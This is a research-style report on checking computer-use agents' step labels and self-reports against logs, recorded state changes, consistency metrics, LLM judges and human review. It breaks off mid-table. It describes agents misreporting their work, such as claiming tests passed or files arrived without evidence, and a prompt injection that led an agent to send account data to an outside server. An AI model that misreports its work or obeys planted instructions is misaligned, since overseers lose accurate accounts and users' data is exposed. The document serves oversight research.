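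## Checking labels against what changed on the computer

In a user study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant had an agent order a Hawaiian pizza, then added garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

A summary that matched this log perfectly would still have been wrong, and finding the error required looking at the cart itself. A more general check compares each label with the state changes during its step, which are recorded differences in the computer or an online account.

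### From a label to a list of changes

The check has four stages:

1. List the changes that the label implies. "Add three items to the cart" implies three new entries.
2. Record the state just before the step's first event and just after its last.
3. Compute the difference between the two records.
4. Compare that difference with the list from stage 1.

The model should finish the list before it receives the difference. If its input already shows that the cart holds two items, it may interpret the label more loosely to make it match the cart.

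For the third stage, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, treat an application's state as tables of records, each with a unique identifier. They define three kinds of change:

added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

modified = {(x, x′) : x and x′ have the same identifier and x ≠ x′}

T_before and T_after are the sets of records in a table before and after the work, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Taken literally, the formulas count an edited record under all three headings, because its old version is only in T_before and its new version is only in T_after. Comparing only identifiers in the first two formulas avoids this.

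If C is the set of changes that the label claims and D is the set of observed changes, the last stage sorts them into three groups:

- **claimed and observed:** C ∩ D
- **claimed but not observed:** C \ D
- **observed but not claimed:** D \ C

If the shopping cart started empty, two items belong in the first group and one in the second.

The record from before the step is necessary because a cart with three items may already have had one of them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) requires visible evidence that an agent made a change, so that the agent isn't credited with something that was already true. The label "Turn on WiFi" would fail this test on the phones where WiFi was already on.

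Pysklo and colleagues require every change to match one that the task calls for or to affect only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. They count any other change as a side effect, and a single side effect reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

*Agent-Diff* tests whether an agent did what the user asked. A check on labels can use the same rule to test whether the summary is true. The label "Download the August invoice" would pass if the agent downloaded that invoice, even if the user had asked for a different file.

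### The three labels of the invoice summary

| Label | Claimed and observed | Claimed but not observed | Observed but not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in to the portal | A signed-in session | – | New billing terms, if the check can read the supplier's account records |
| Download the September invoice | – | September's invoice in Downloads | August's invoice in Downloads; twelve files gone |
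| Email the invoice to Priya | A message to Priya | September's invoice attached | August's invoice attached |

The label omits the deletion. This is the easiest error to catch because twelve files that exist before event 4 are missing after event 8.

A check that only counts files won't catch the August file, because it finds one new invoice, as the label implies. The check must include the file's name, or its contents if the name is something like "invoice.pdf". *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes the same weakness in a check that matches only operations and their targets, which passes when an agent writes the wrong text to the right file.

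A change in the billing terms may leave no trace on the user's computer. If the portal's account page shows which terms apply, the check can compare that page before and after the step. Otherwise the label "Sign in to the portal" passes the check. Even with access to the account, the check could miss the change if its ignore list is too broad. Signing in routinely updates fields such as the last login time, and someone writing the list could mistake a "terms version" field for another routine update.

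The check can also distinguish the late boundary from the early one, which the segmentation scores could not. Suppose both versions have accurate labels for the reference steps. With the late boundary, the download step includes opening the Downloads folder, but that makes no lasting change, so the check finds no mismatch. With the early boundary, the email step includes the deletion. The check then flags the clean-up step, because its label describes a deletion that its events didn't cause, and the email step, because its label leaves out the deletion.

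### Where to read the state

| Source | What it could show in the invoice run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The pop-up, the shorter list of files, the name of the attachment | Anything off screen or behind another window |
| Page or accessibility tree | The exact text and settings of elements on the page | Data that the page doesn't contain |
| File system | The new invoice and the twelve missing files | Changes to online accounts |
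| Application database | The supplier's record of the accepted terms | Other applications; users often have no access |
| Network requests | The requests that accepted the terms and sent the message | Changes made only on the computer, and sometimes whether a request took effect |
| Operating-system tracing | Which program deleted the files or opened a connection | What a remote server did afterward |

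The accessibility tree is a structured description of the screen that software provides for screen readers and similar tools.

Screenshots are the easiest source to collect, but a problem may become visible in them long after its cause. In an example from *CUADebug*, a user asked an agent to turn faint slide numbers red. The agent clicked once, which selected the frame around the number instead of the text. It then formatted the slide and reported success, but the number stayed grey. The last screenshot shows the failure but not which click caused it. Even with screenshots from before and after each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the exact step that caused the failure in only 29.4% of one agent's failed runs.

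Reading the page is more precise. The test method in *WebChoreArena* (2025) extracts chosen elements from a page after the agent finishes and compares them with the expected values. This works well for changes described in a label, because a checker can use the label to find where to look. It's less useful for changes missing from the label, which could be on any page.

Network requests cover more actions, but a request doesn't prove that anything changed. In one test run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent sent a request that named the wrong person to approve a permission. The system refused the request, and its state didn't change. A summary based on requests might report an approval that never happened, while one based only on the final state would omit the attempt, which a reader may also want to know about.

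Requiring a particular browser request can also produce false alarms. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) contrasts tests that look for a specific request with tests that examine the resulting website. An agent that reaches the same result by another route fails the first kind of test but passes the second. ServiceNow's *network event based evaluation*, which documents a tool for request-based tests, lists the page's visual state among the things these tests can't check.

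Better checks can also reduce the number of successes wrongly marked as failures. *WebArena Verified* revised an established set of web tasks by adding checks of the website's underlying data, clarifying the instructions and improving the text matching. For one agent, these changes together reduced that number by about 11%.

### Catching unexpected changes

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EffectMatch, a system that compares all the changes within a defined area against a list approved in advance. Where possible, it holds the changes in a reversible form and saves them only if they match the list.

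The check has to cover more than the record the agent meant to change. Suppose an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent issues the right command, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice confirms the new status but doesn't reveal the notification. The notification isn't in the agent's log either, because the agent issued only the one command.

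The researchers tested this kind of hidden fault on three database tasks. A rule-based check of the agent's commands blocked all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the commands, but none of the 27 faults that automatic rules in the database introduced. EffectMatch blocked all 27. Comparing a label with the events in a log has the same limitation as checking the commands.

A second test used twelve shopping, customer support and travel tasks. The correct changes were worked out from the request, the starting data and the business rules, and then faults were introduced, such as a missing change or an altered value.

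| | EffectMatch | Reject only after a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results blocked | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Clean runs accepted | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The simpler method also blocked 12 runs in which a repeated command had done no harm. In a larger comparison with 618 clean runs, it rejected 21 because the agent had hit an error and recovered, while EffectMatch accepted all 618.

These perfect scores probably overstate what a label check could achieve. The researchers knew exactly which changes to expect, and the faults fell within the area EffectMatch monitors. Labels are vaguer than that. "Clear out Downloads", for example, doesn't specify which files to delete, so a check based on it can't distinguish deleting twelve old installers from deleting eleven installers and a tax return.

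EffectMatch returns "indeterminate" when it can't confirm that its evidence covers every relevant change. A label check needs this verdict too. Without access to the supplier's records, the label "Sign in to the portal" should count as unverified, not correct.

### Changes that arrive late

Some changes take effect only after a step has ended. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied this in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, using a live service that stores files at several sites. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to another site or delete a file from every site within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the files every three seconds until the deadline.

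Under normal conditions, 33 of 56 attempts to copy and 40 of 56 attempts to delete succeeded in time. The table shows how often four other ways of judging success disagreed with the separate program. A false pass is a failed attempt that was accepted, and a false alarm is a successful attempt that was not accepted.

| Basis for the decision | False passes, copying | False alarms, copying | False passes, deletion |
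|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 of 23 | 9 of 33 | 12 of 16 |
| No error from a command or the service | 14 of 23 | 1 of 33 | 11 of 16 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 of 23 | 20 of 33 | 0 of 16 |
| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 of 23 | 0 of 33 | 9 of 16 |

Checking the files once almost always gave the right answer for copies but gave the wrong answer for more than half of the failed deletions. The errors on deletions may occur because a file's name can disappear before every site has removed its contents.

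The language model accepted none of the failed attempts, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, mostly because it couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that other models that also read only a record of the work often relied on an agent's confident closing words instead of verified changes. Yang and colleagues' detector for coding agents' reports did much better. It found 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct, but it too compares claims with records of the work, not with the computer's current state.

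Checking the computer too soon after an action can make a true label seem false. When Orzechowski and colleagues recalculated their results with a ten-second deadline, 37 of the 56 copies arrived too late, compared with four at 30 seconds. A late change can also be attributed to the wrong step. If a file arrives after the agent has started the next step, the copying step seems to have done nothing, and the next step seems to have added a file that its label doesn't mention. A summarizer could mark the copy as pending and check again later, but it would still need the file's name or some other identifier to connect the file to the earlier step.

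An agent can see the state and still report it incorrectly. In 20 of the 21 cases where an agent wrongly reported a finished copy, it had checked the service first. Six times it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five times it took the successful start of a transfer as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. A simple program that compares the expected file size with the actual one avoids these mistakes.

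### What a comparison can't show

Reading a file or sending a copy elsewhere may change nothing on the computer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden message, which made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. The list stayed the same, so comparing files before and after would not have revealed the transfer.

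AgentSight traces activity from inside the operating system, including program launches, opened files and network connections. It also captures the messages between the agent and its language model, and connects the intent in those messages to later actions by checking which program started which, how soon an action followed a message, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both. It reduced the 521 events in this attack to 37, which a second language model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

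AgentSight's tracing slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. The evidence on detection comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how often AgentSight would raise a false alarm about ordinary work.

Comparing two snapshots can also miss a change that the agent reverses before the second one. If an agent makes a private document public for a minute and then makes it private again, the snapshots match, even though a stranger may have read it. Recording every change instead of the net difference would reveal the temporary change but produce a longer list.

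While an agent works, other programs may also change the computer by installing updates or synchronizing files, and a colleague may edit the same online document. Pysklo and colleagues avoid these outside changes by giving each run a fresh, isolated copy of the applications. AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's own program and the programs it starts. This works well when the agent runs commands, but an agent that clicks in a browser acts through a program that may also be loading pages and saving files for other reasons.

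A comparison also cannot show why a change happened. The person who wanted a truck with 12-inch wheels and someone who wanted the cheapest truck would leave identical bookings. In the invoice run, the names of the deleted files might show that they were installers, but not whether the agent deleted them because the user had asked or because the disk was full.

### Whether better evidence would fix the grouping

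MAP has a separate field for each action's consequence, though it doesn't compare recorded states. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that this field matched manual annotation for 87.3% of actions in the average log. MAP was less accurate about which element the user acted on (81.8%) and which element changed (77.3%).

Accuracy in the consequence field was lowest, at 79.2%, for an agent using the ordinary interface, compared with 90.0% for sighted users. Only five logs came from that agent, so the gap may not generalize.

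MAP made method-level errors about as often when its lower-level label was right (37.3%) as when that label was wrong (36.2%). It described 642 actions correctly at the lower level but wrongly at the method level, and 393 correctly at the method level but wrongly at the lower level.

These figures imply about 870 method-level errors among the 2,342 actions. The total would also be about 870 if every lower-level label were correct and 37.3% of actions still had method-level errors. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding sequence and boundary placement affect the method level more than any single lower-level label does.

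The researchers did not correct the lower-level labels and rerun the grouping, so this comparison isn't an experiment. The labels are also too general to include details such as the billing terms. A recorded state change could supply the new terms or a file name, and those details might help a model group events in ways that MAP's labels can't.

State changes can only narrow down where a boundary belongs. In the invoice run, the download at event 5 and the deletion at event 8 both change the Downloads folder. Between them, the agent opens the folder at event 6 and selects files at event 7, but neither action makes a lasting change. The state record therefore doesn't show why the agent opened the folder, so the boundary could come after event 5, 6 or 7.

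A researcher who studies how people organize their work may care which of these boundaries is right, but someone checking the agent can accept any of them, because each keeps the deletion out of the download step. The state record doesn't prove that a boundary is needed, since two changes may serve one purpose, as when someone saves a document twice. But when a step contains a change missing from its label, a program can repair the summary without knowing the purpose of the change. It can either split the step or add the change to the label, for example "permanently deleted twelve files".

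## Scoring labels with measures built for text summaries

Comparing labels with state changes works only if someone recorded the state. Researchers often have only the log and the labels, so they have to judge from the log whether the labels are true. People who study text summaries face a similar problem when they check whether a summary is factually consistent with its source document, meaning that the document supports every claim in the summary.

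Older scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. This can miss a reversed meaning, as *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) shows. Adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but leaves every other word in place. Newer measures check meaning through entailment, questions or atomic facts.

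### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate the probability that one text entails another. Researchers trained most of these models on single sentences, and early attempts to apply them to whole documents did little better than guessing.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, solved much of the problem by splitting both texts into sentences and scoring every pair:

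score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. Each summary sentence's score is its highest Eᵢⱼ across all source sentences, and the summary's score is the average over its N sentences. In one example, the source did not support the last of three summary sentences. When the NLI model compared the full source with the full summary, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91. Scored separately, the three sentences received 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67.

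A version with a small trained component reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) developed the approach further. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes both and uses them to evaluate biomedical abstracts. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples of seven language tasks, and compares each summary sentence with overlapping passages of the source. MiniCheck was trained on artificial examples that require combining several facts and sentences, and gives each summary sentence a yes-or-no verdict.

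### Questions and answers

Wang, Cho and Lewis's QAGS measure uses one model to write questions about the summary. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average similarity of the paired answers. For a rugby report, for example, the model answered "Who scored their first try of the season?" with "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article.

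On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS correlated at 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On another set, whose summaries reworded the articles more heavily, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13.

Questions written from the summary can't reveal what the summary leaves out. In the invoice run, the label "Download the September invoice" might prompt the question "Which month?", which would expose the error if the log included the file's name. But no label would prompt a question about deleted files. Laban and colleagues describe a later measure, QuestEval, that also uses questions written from the source. For a log, many of those questions would be about scrolling and opening pages.

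### Atomic facts

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are too small to divide further, and calculates the share of them that a source supports. Cohen and colleagues count "a one-way flight" as one fact and "a flight from London to Kigali" as two.

*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) applies the idea in both directions. In one case, an agent's answer contained about 14 facts and the reference about 12, with five in common, so precision was about 36% and recall about 42%. The agent lowered its precision by using the wrong datasets and its recall by leaving out the time windows for the analysis.

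### How accurate these checks are on ordinary text

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims with source documents and human verdicts. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published system had an average balanced accuracy of 79.45% in mid-November 2026. Their own system, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, a statistical tie. They work for the company that makes the system, but they finalized it before the test and ran the test once.

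A balanced accuracy near 80% still allows many errors. Two of the three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but also about 33% of unsupported ones.

Rewording can also change a score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six measures on summaries reworded in seven ways that kept their meaning, for example with synonyms or equivalent negations. The scores of all six shifted to some degree. MiniCheck was fairly stable but had trouble with the negations. The measures were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source. Action logs may therefore be especially difficult, since they contain many similar clicks and page loads.

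### What changes when the source is a log

An NLI model can infer little from "click (491, 224)", so another model must first describe the events in sentences. The score then measures whether the label agrees with those descriptions, which may be wrong.

Some labels also depend on several events together. No single event in the invoice run entails "Clear out Downloads", because the agent opened the folder, selected the files and deleted them in separate actions. SummaC, which scores a label by its best match with a single event, could give this correct label a low score.

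Errors in order and number cause the opposite problem. Each part of "Deleted the files after sending the invoice" has a matching event, but the order is wrong. The two downloads in "Downloaded the invoice twice" could both be matched to the single download in the log.

A claim that something did not happen is even harder to check. "Made no changes to the supplier account" is true only if no event changed the account, so a checker has to examine the whole log. Mujahid and colleagues handled long documents by retrieving the passages most similar to each claim, which would not be enough for claims like this. When an agent reported that it had left a file alone, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the claim as supported if no logged action touched that file.

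A label may describe a true outcome that the log doesn't record. Laban and colleagues distinguish accuracy from consistency, since a summary that adds correct background information is accurate but inconsistent with its source. Similarly, "Deleted twelve old installers" could be accurate but inconsistent with a log that doesn't record the file names. A low score can therefore mean that a label is false and needs correcting, or only that the log can't confirm it and someone needs to check the computer.

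Even with perfect event descriptions, leaving out a label can raise a summary's consistency score. Suppose the three labels of the automatic summary score 0.95, 0.05 ("September") and 0.95, for an average of 0.65. Removing "September" raises the average to 0.95, although the summary then no longer covers events 4–8.

### Bi-Fact on the invoice summary

Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, designed the measure of precision and recall that Cohen and colleagues used to score inferred goals. It has four steps:

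1. A language model divides the reference statement into atomic facts. This list stays the same for every system under test.
2. The model divides the automatic statement, using the reference list as a guide so that the facts are of similar size.
3. It checks whether the automatic statement as a whole implies each reference fact. The share that it implies is the recall.
4. It checks whether the reference as a whole implies each automatic fact. That share is the precision.

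For the invoice run, a reference that describes what happened might contain these ten facts:

| Reference fact | Implied by the automatic summary? |
|---|---|
| Signed in to the portal | Yes |
| Accepted new billing terms | No |
| Downloaded an invoice | Yes |
| The downloaded invoice was August's | No |
| Deleted files from Downloads | No |
| There were twelve files | No |
| The deletion was permanent | No |
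| Emailed the invoice | Yes |
| The recipient was Priya | Yes |
| The emailed invoice was August's | No |

Recall is 4/10, or 0.40. The automatic summary contains five facts: signing in, downloading an invoice, the month of September, emailing the invoice and Priya as the recipient. All but the month are correct, so precision is 0.80 and F1 is 0.53. Precision alone would not show how much the summary leaves out.

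But Bi-Fact gives every fact the same weight. If the summary named August in both places, its precision would be 1.00, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.75. The scores would be much better, but the summary would still omit the deletion and the billing terms.

The score also depends on how the model divides the reference into facts. If it counted the permanent deletion of twelve files as one fact instead of three, the original summary's recall would be 4/8, or 0.50. Using the same list of facts for every system makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make that division more correct than another.

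A list of facts also helps locate where a summary went wrong. Cohen and colleagues traced facts through their two-stage system and found that it lost 16% of the reference facts when describing single actions and 18% of the rest when combining the descriptions. The same analysis could show whether a model dropped the billing terms when it described event 3 or when it labelled the step.

Caduri and colleagues tested Bi-Fact on 400 pairs of statements from the study by Berkovitch and colleagues, in which people had judged whether the two statements in each pair described the same task. They used a tenth of the pairs to set the thresholds and the rest for testing. Precision and recall in this table are measured against people's judgments.

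| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.529 | 0.787 | 0.632 | 0.301 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.895 | 0.470 | 0.614 | 0.467 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.963 | 0.513 | 0.669 | 0.316 |
| Bi-Fact | 0.658 | 0.799 | 0.722 | 0.508 |

Bi-Fact has the highest F1, but about a third of the pairs it accepted were not matches. In a second test, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with facts that people had marked by hand, compared with 0.52 for entailment. This test had only 36 pairs.

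The ranking of systems can also depend on the measure. Cohen and colleagues tested three ways of using a small Qwen model on Android recordings. Fine-tuning it on whole recordings ranked last by Bi-Fact's F1 and first by entailment in both directions.

### Why embedding similarity is weak evidence

Yan and colleagues scored intention labels by the cosine similarity of their embeddings so that a correct label could use different words. For example, "book a taxi" and "order a ride" should count as equivalent. However, a label can be similar to the reference overall but wrong in the one detail that matters.

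A very simple embedding, with one number for each word, shows how this happens. If a reference has n different words and a label replaces one of them, their cosine similarity is (n − 1)/n. If a label instead uses only m of the reference's words and adds none, the similarity is √(m/n). Take the twelve-word reference "Sign in to the supplier's portal and then download its August invoice":

| Label | Correct? | Similarity |
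|---|---|---|
| Sign in to the supplier's portal and then download its September invoice | No | 0.92 |
| Download August invoice | Yes | 0.50 |

The long label scores much higher than the short one, despite giving the wrong month. The short label is true, though it leaves out the sign-in. Adding more correct words to the long label would make the wrong month affect its score even less.

Real embedding models capture meaning instead of counting words, so their numbers would differ. They should place "bill" close to "invoice", but they are also likely to place "August" close to "September", since people use the names of months in similar ways.

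The test of Bi-Fact supports part of this criticism. Embedding similarity missed almost half of the statements that people considered equivalent, so it often gave correct labels low scores. But when it accepted a pair, it was right 96% of the time, possibly because few of the wrong statements in that data differed from the reference by a single word.

One of the published numbers for embedding similarity must be wrong. Embedding similarity had higher precision and recall than entailment on the same pairs, so its kappa should also be higher, but the table gives 0.316 for embedding similarity and 0.467 for entailment. The precision and recall for embedding similarity imply a kappa of about 0.54, which would be slightly better than Bi-Fact's. The test is therefore weak evidence that Bi-Fact judges whole statements better than embeddings do. Bi-Fact's clearer advantage is that it identifies which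 facts differ.

Yan and colleagues also report BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the reference label is "Download the August invoice", BLEU-4 in its basic form gives zero to both "Download the September invoice", which is wrong, and "Get the August invoice", which is correct, because neither shares a run of four words with the reference.

### What agents' own reports leave out

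Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' reports on their own work against the logs, without a reference summary. The collection had 5,851 sessions, but each measure covers only the sessions that have the necessary records.

Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim) / (all actions)

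Average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to an average of 9.4% of actions. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Recoverability measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action the report implied, choosing from reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organizing tasks and other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the number of each type with the number in the log and found an average F1 of 0.20.

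Both results depend heavily on the length of the reports. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with the median four claims could refer to at most 6.8% of the median log's 59 actions. A list of four correct action types has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14. The model also had instructions not to add actions that the agent had only plausibly taken. These figures show that reports are very short compared with logs, but not whether they leave out anything important.

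Omission would also be a poor score for grouped steps, because one label can correctly describe fifty file reads and still match only one of them. In the invoice run, the automatic summary makes three claims and has an omission of at least 0.75. An accurate summary that mentions the billing terms, the August invoice and the deletion makes five claims and still has an omission of 0.58, although most of what it omits is harmless, such as opening a folder.

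The finding about plans is less affected by length. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted the plan, the log and the report into lists of action types. They then calculated how much of the report's list appeared, in the same order, in each of the other two:

lean toward the plan = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one, reads another and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan but only one of the two is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

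Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median lean was zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But the lean increased as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and accounting for the lengths of the three lists barely changed this relationship. This doesn't show that agents meant to mislead anyone, or that their statements about results were wrong.

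Individual reports show more clearly what can go wrong. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but the only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected an automated build and read some files.

Nothing in the log rules out that the tests passed, but the agent had no evidence that they did. Comparing action types would not catch this error, because a text search and a test run both count as running a command. A checker would need to look for the specific action that verifies each stated result.

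Claude Code produced 82.9% of the sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also considered a collection of interface logs, but it contained no text written by the agents to compare with their actions.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Many of these measures depend on a language model to check whether a log supports a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested one such model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 99 claims that their simpler matching rules could not settle. They coded the same claims by hand without seeing the model's results.

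| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand coding: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Hand coding: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The judge marked 67% of the claims as supported, while hand coding marked 36%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of only 0.185. The judge rejected 26 (41%) of the 63 claims that hand coding found unsupported. Of the 66 claims the judge accepted, hand coding found only 29 supported.

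The judge's balanced accuracy on this sample was about 61%, far below the best scores on LLM-AggreFact. The comparison is rough because these were the harder claims, and the researchers chose the sample to include each kind of verdict. Still, good results on documents don't guarantee good results on logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly drew no conclusions from the judge's overall rate of unsupported claims.

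Two judges can also disagree widely about the same output. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 check step descriptions from Task Model Induction and two simpler methods:

| Method | Accurate according to GPT-5.5 | Accurate according to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Workflow summary | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Direct generation | 23.4% | 47.8% |

The judges differ by 38 percentage points on the workflow summary. GPT-5.5 marked most of its descriptions wrong, while Claude marked most of them right. Both ranked the full system first, so its top ranking is fairly secure, but its lead over the workflow summary is 45 points under one judge and 19 under the other.

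Jiang and colleagues compared the judges with two human annotators. On the yes-or-no checks, both judges' pass rates fell between the annotators' rates. However, the annotators reviewed only the full system's output, so the comparison can't show which judge was closer to the truth about the workflow summary. The judges and annotators may also have accepted different descriptions despite their similar pass rates.

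Some variation in scores comes from the system itself. When Jiang and colleagues ran the whole process three more times, the accuracy of the system's step descriptions under GPT-5.5 averaged 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. A difference of two or three points between methods could therefore be due to chance.

Using several models as judges can help, depending on how a system combines their verdicts. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims but caught fewer unsupported ones. That may suit an editor who is tired of false alarms, but someone checking an agent's work might prefer to review any claim that at least one model rejects.

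Agreement between models can help decide what people need to review. When GauntletScore's two cheaper models both found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. But they agreed this way on only 20% of the claims, and nobody has shown that this approach would work as well on action logs.

### What a human check needs

Before relying on an automatic judge, researchers should compare its scores with human judgments on the same kind of log and for every method being tested. A judge that works well for one style of summary may score another unfairly, as could have happened with the workflow summary.

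At least two reviewers should review each item, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Human agreement can be modest even for news summaries. Wang, Cho and Lewis measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and found 0.51 on one set and 0.34 on the other. Laban and colleagues cite evidence that high agreement may require as many as eight annotators.

The question also has to be clear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first allowed "partial" as an answer, and 77% of the judgments were "partial". They then switched to a yes-or-no question about whether any logged action supported the claim. For labels on action logs, reviewers should judge separately whether the label is true, whether the log supports it and whether it leaves out something important. They may need screenshots or recorded state, because a written description of an event can repeat the judge's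 mistake.

A random sample will contain very few irreversible actions, so researchers should add more of them and report those results separately. They should also include plenty of labels that the judge accepted, because any errors it missed will be among them.

The results should report both kinds of error, with their uncertainty. In the sample of 99 claims, the judge caught 41% of the unsupported ones, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to show that the judge is poor, but not to distinguish it from one that catches 45%.

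It also helps to decide in advance what accuracy is good enough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich set a minimum F1 of 0.75 for the model that extracted plans from agents' messages. The model reached 0.814, and they used its output. Their F1 is slightly unusual because it combines the share of extracted steps that were correct with the share of passages that had no missing steps, but the model could still have failed to meet the minimum.

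A check of a judge applies only to the model and instructions tested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a version of their model identified by its release date because a provider can change the model behind a general name. If the judge, its instructions or the type of log changes, people need to check a new sample.

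## What readers understand from grouped and raw logs

The scores described so far compare a summary with a reference, the log or the state of the computer, and none of them involves a person reading the summary. Even the measure of recoverability used a language model as its reader. Several studies from 2026 asked people to check agents' work using different displays.

Together, the studies measured whether readers find facts, whether they detect errors, how confident they are and how long they take. A display can improve some of these outcomes without improving the others. Someone who reads the automatic summary of the invoice run could correctly say within seconds that the message went to Priya, but would probably miss the deletion and still feel sure that the agent had done its job.

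### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its user can watch, correct it or take over. Its display shows the steps of the plan, each action and regular screenshots. When a user collapses a step, a short summary replaces its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

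In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza (the source of the shopping-cart error), listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

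Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or not divided into meaningful units. The study tested only one display, so it can't show whether better grouping would have helped.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A text explained the answer, with links to screenshots as citations. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

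| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers imply that participants made 23 judgments with each display and got 9, 12 and 15 right. A gap of six judgments could easily be due to chance. Each display also had its own tasks, and those for the list of requirements may have been easier. Participants who used the list took longest and went back to the full record most often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text), so the extra time and checking may explain some of their correct answers.

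The third study tested a design that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with a short cited summary and linked both to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

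| Outcome | Ordinary record | New design | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide, so the new design may not have saved any time, and its effect on misplaced confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

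It's possible to work out the number of judgments behind these results from the published averages:

| Judgment | Ordinary record | New design |
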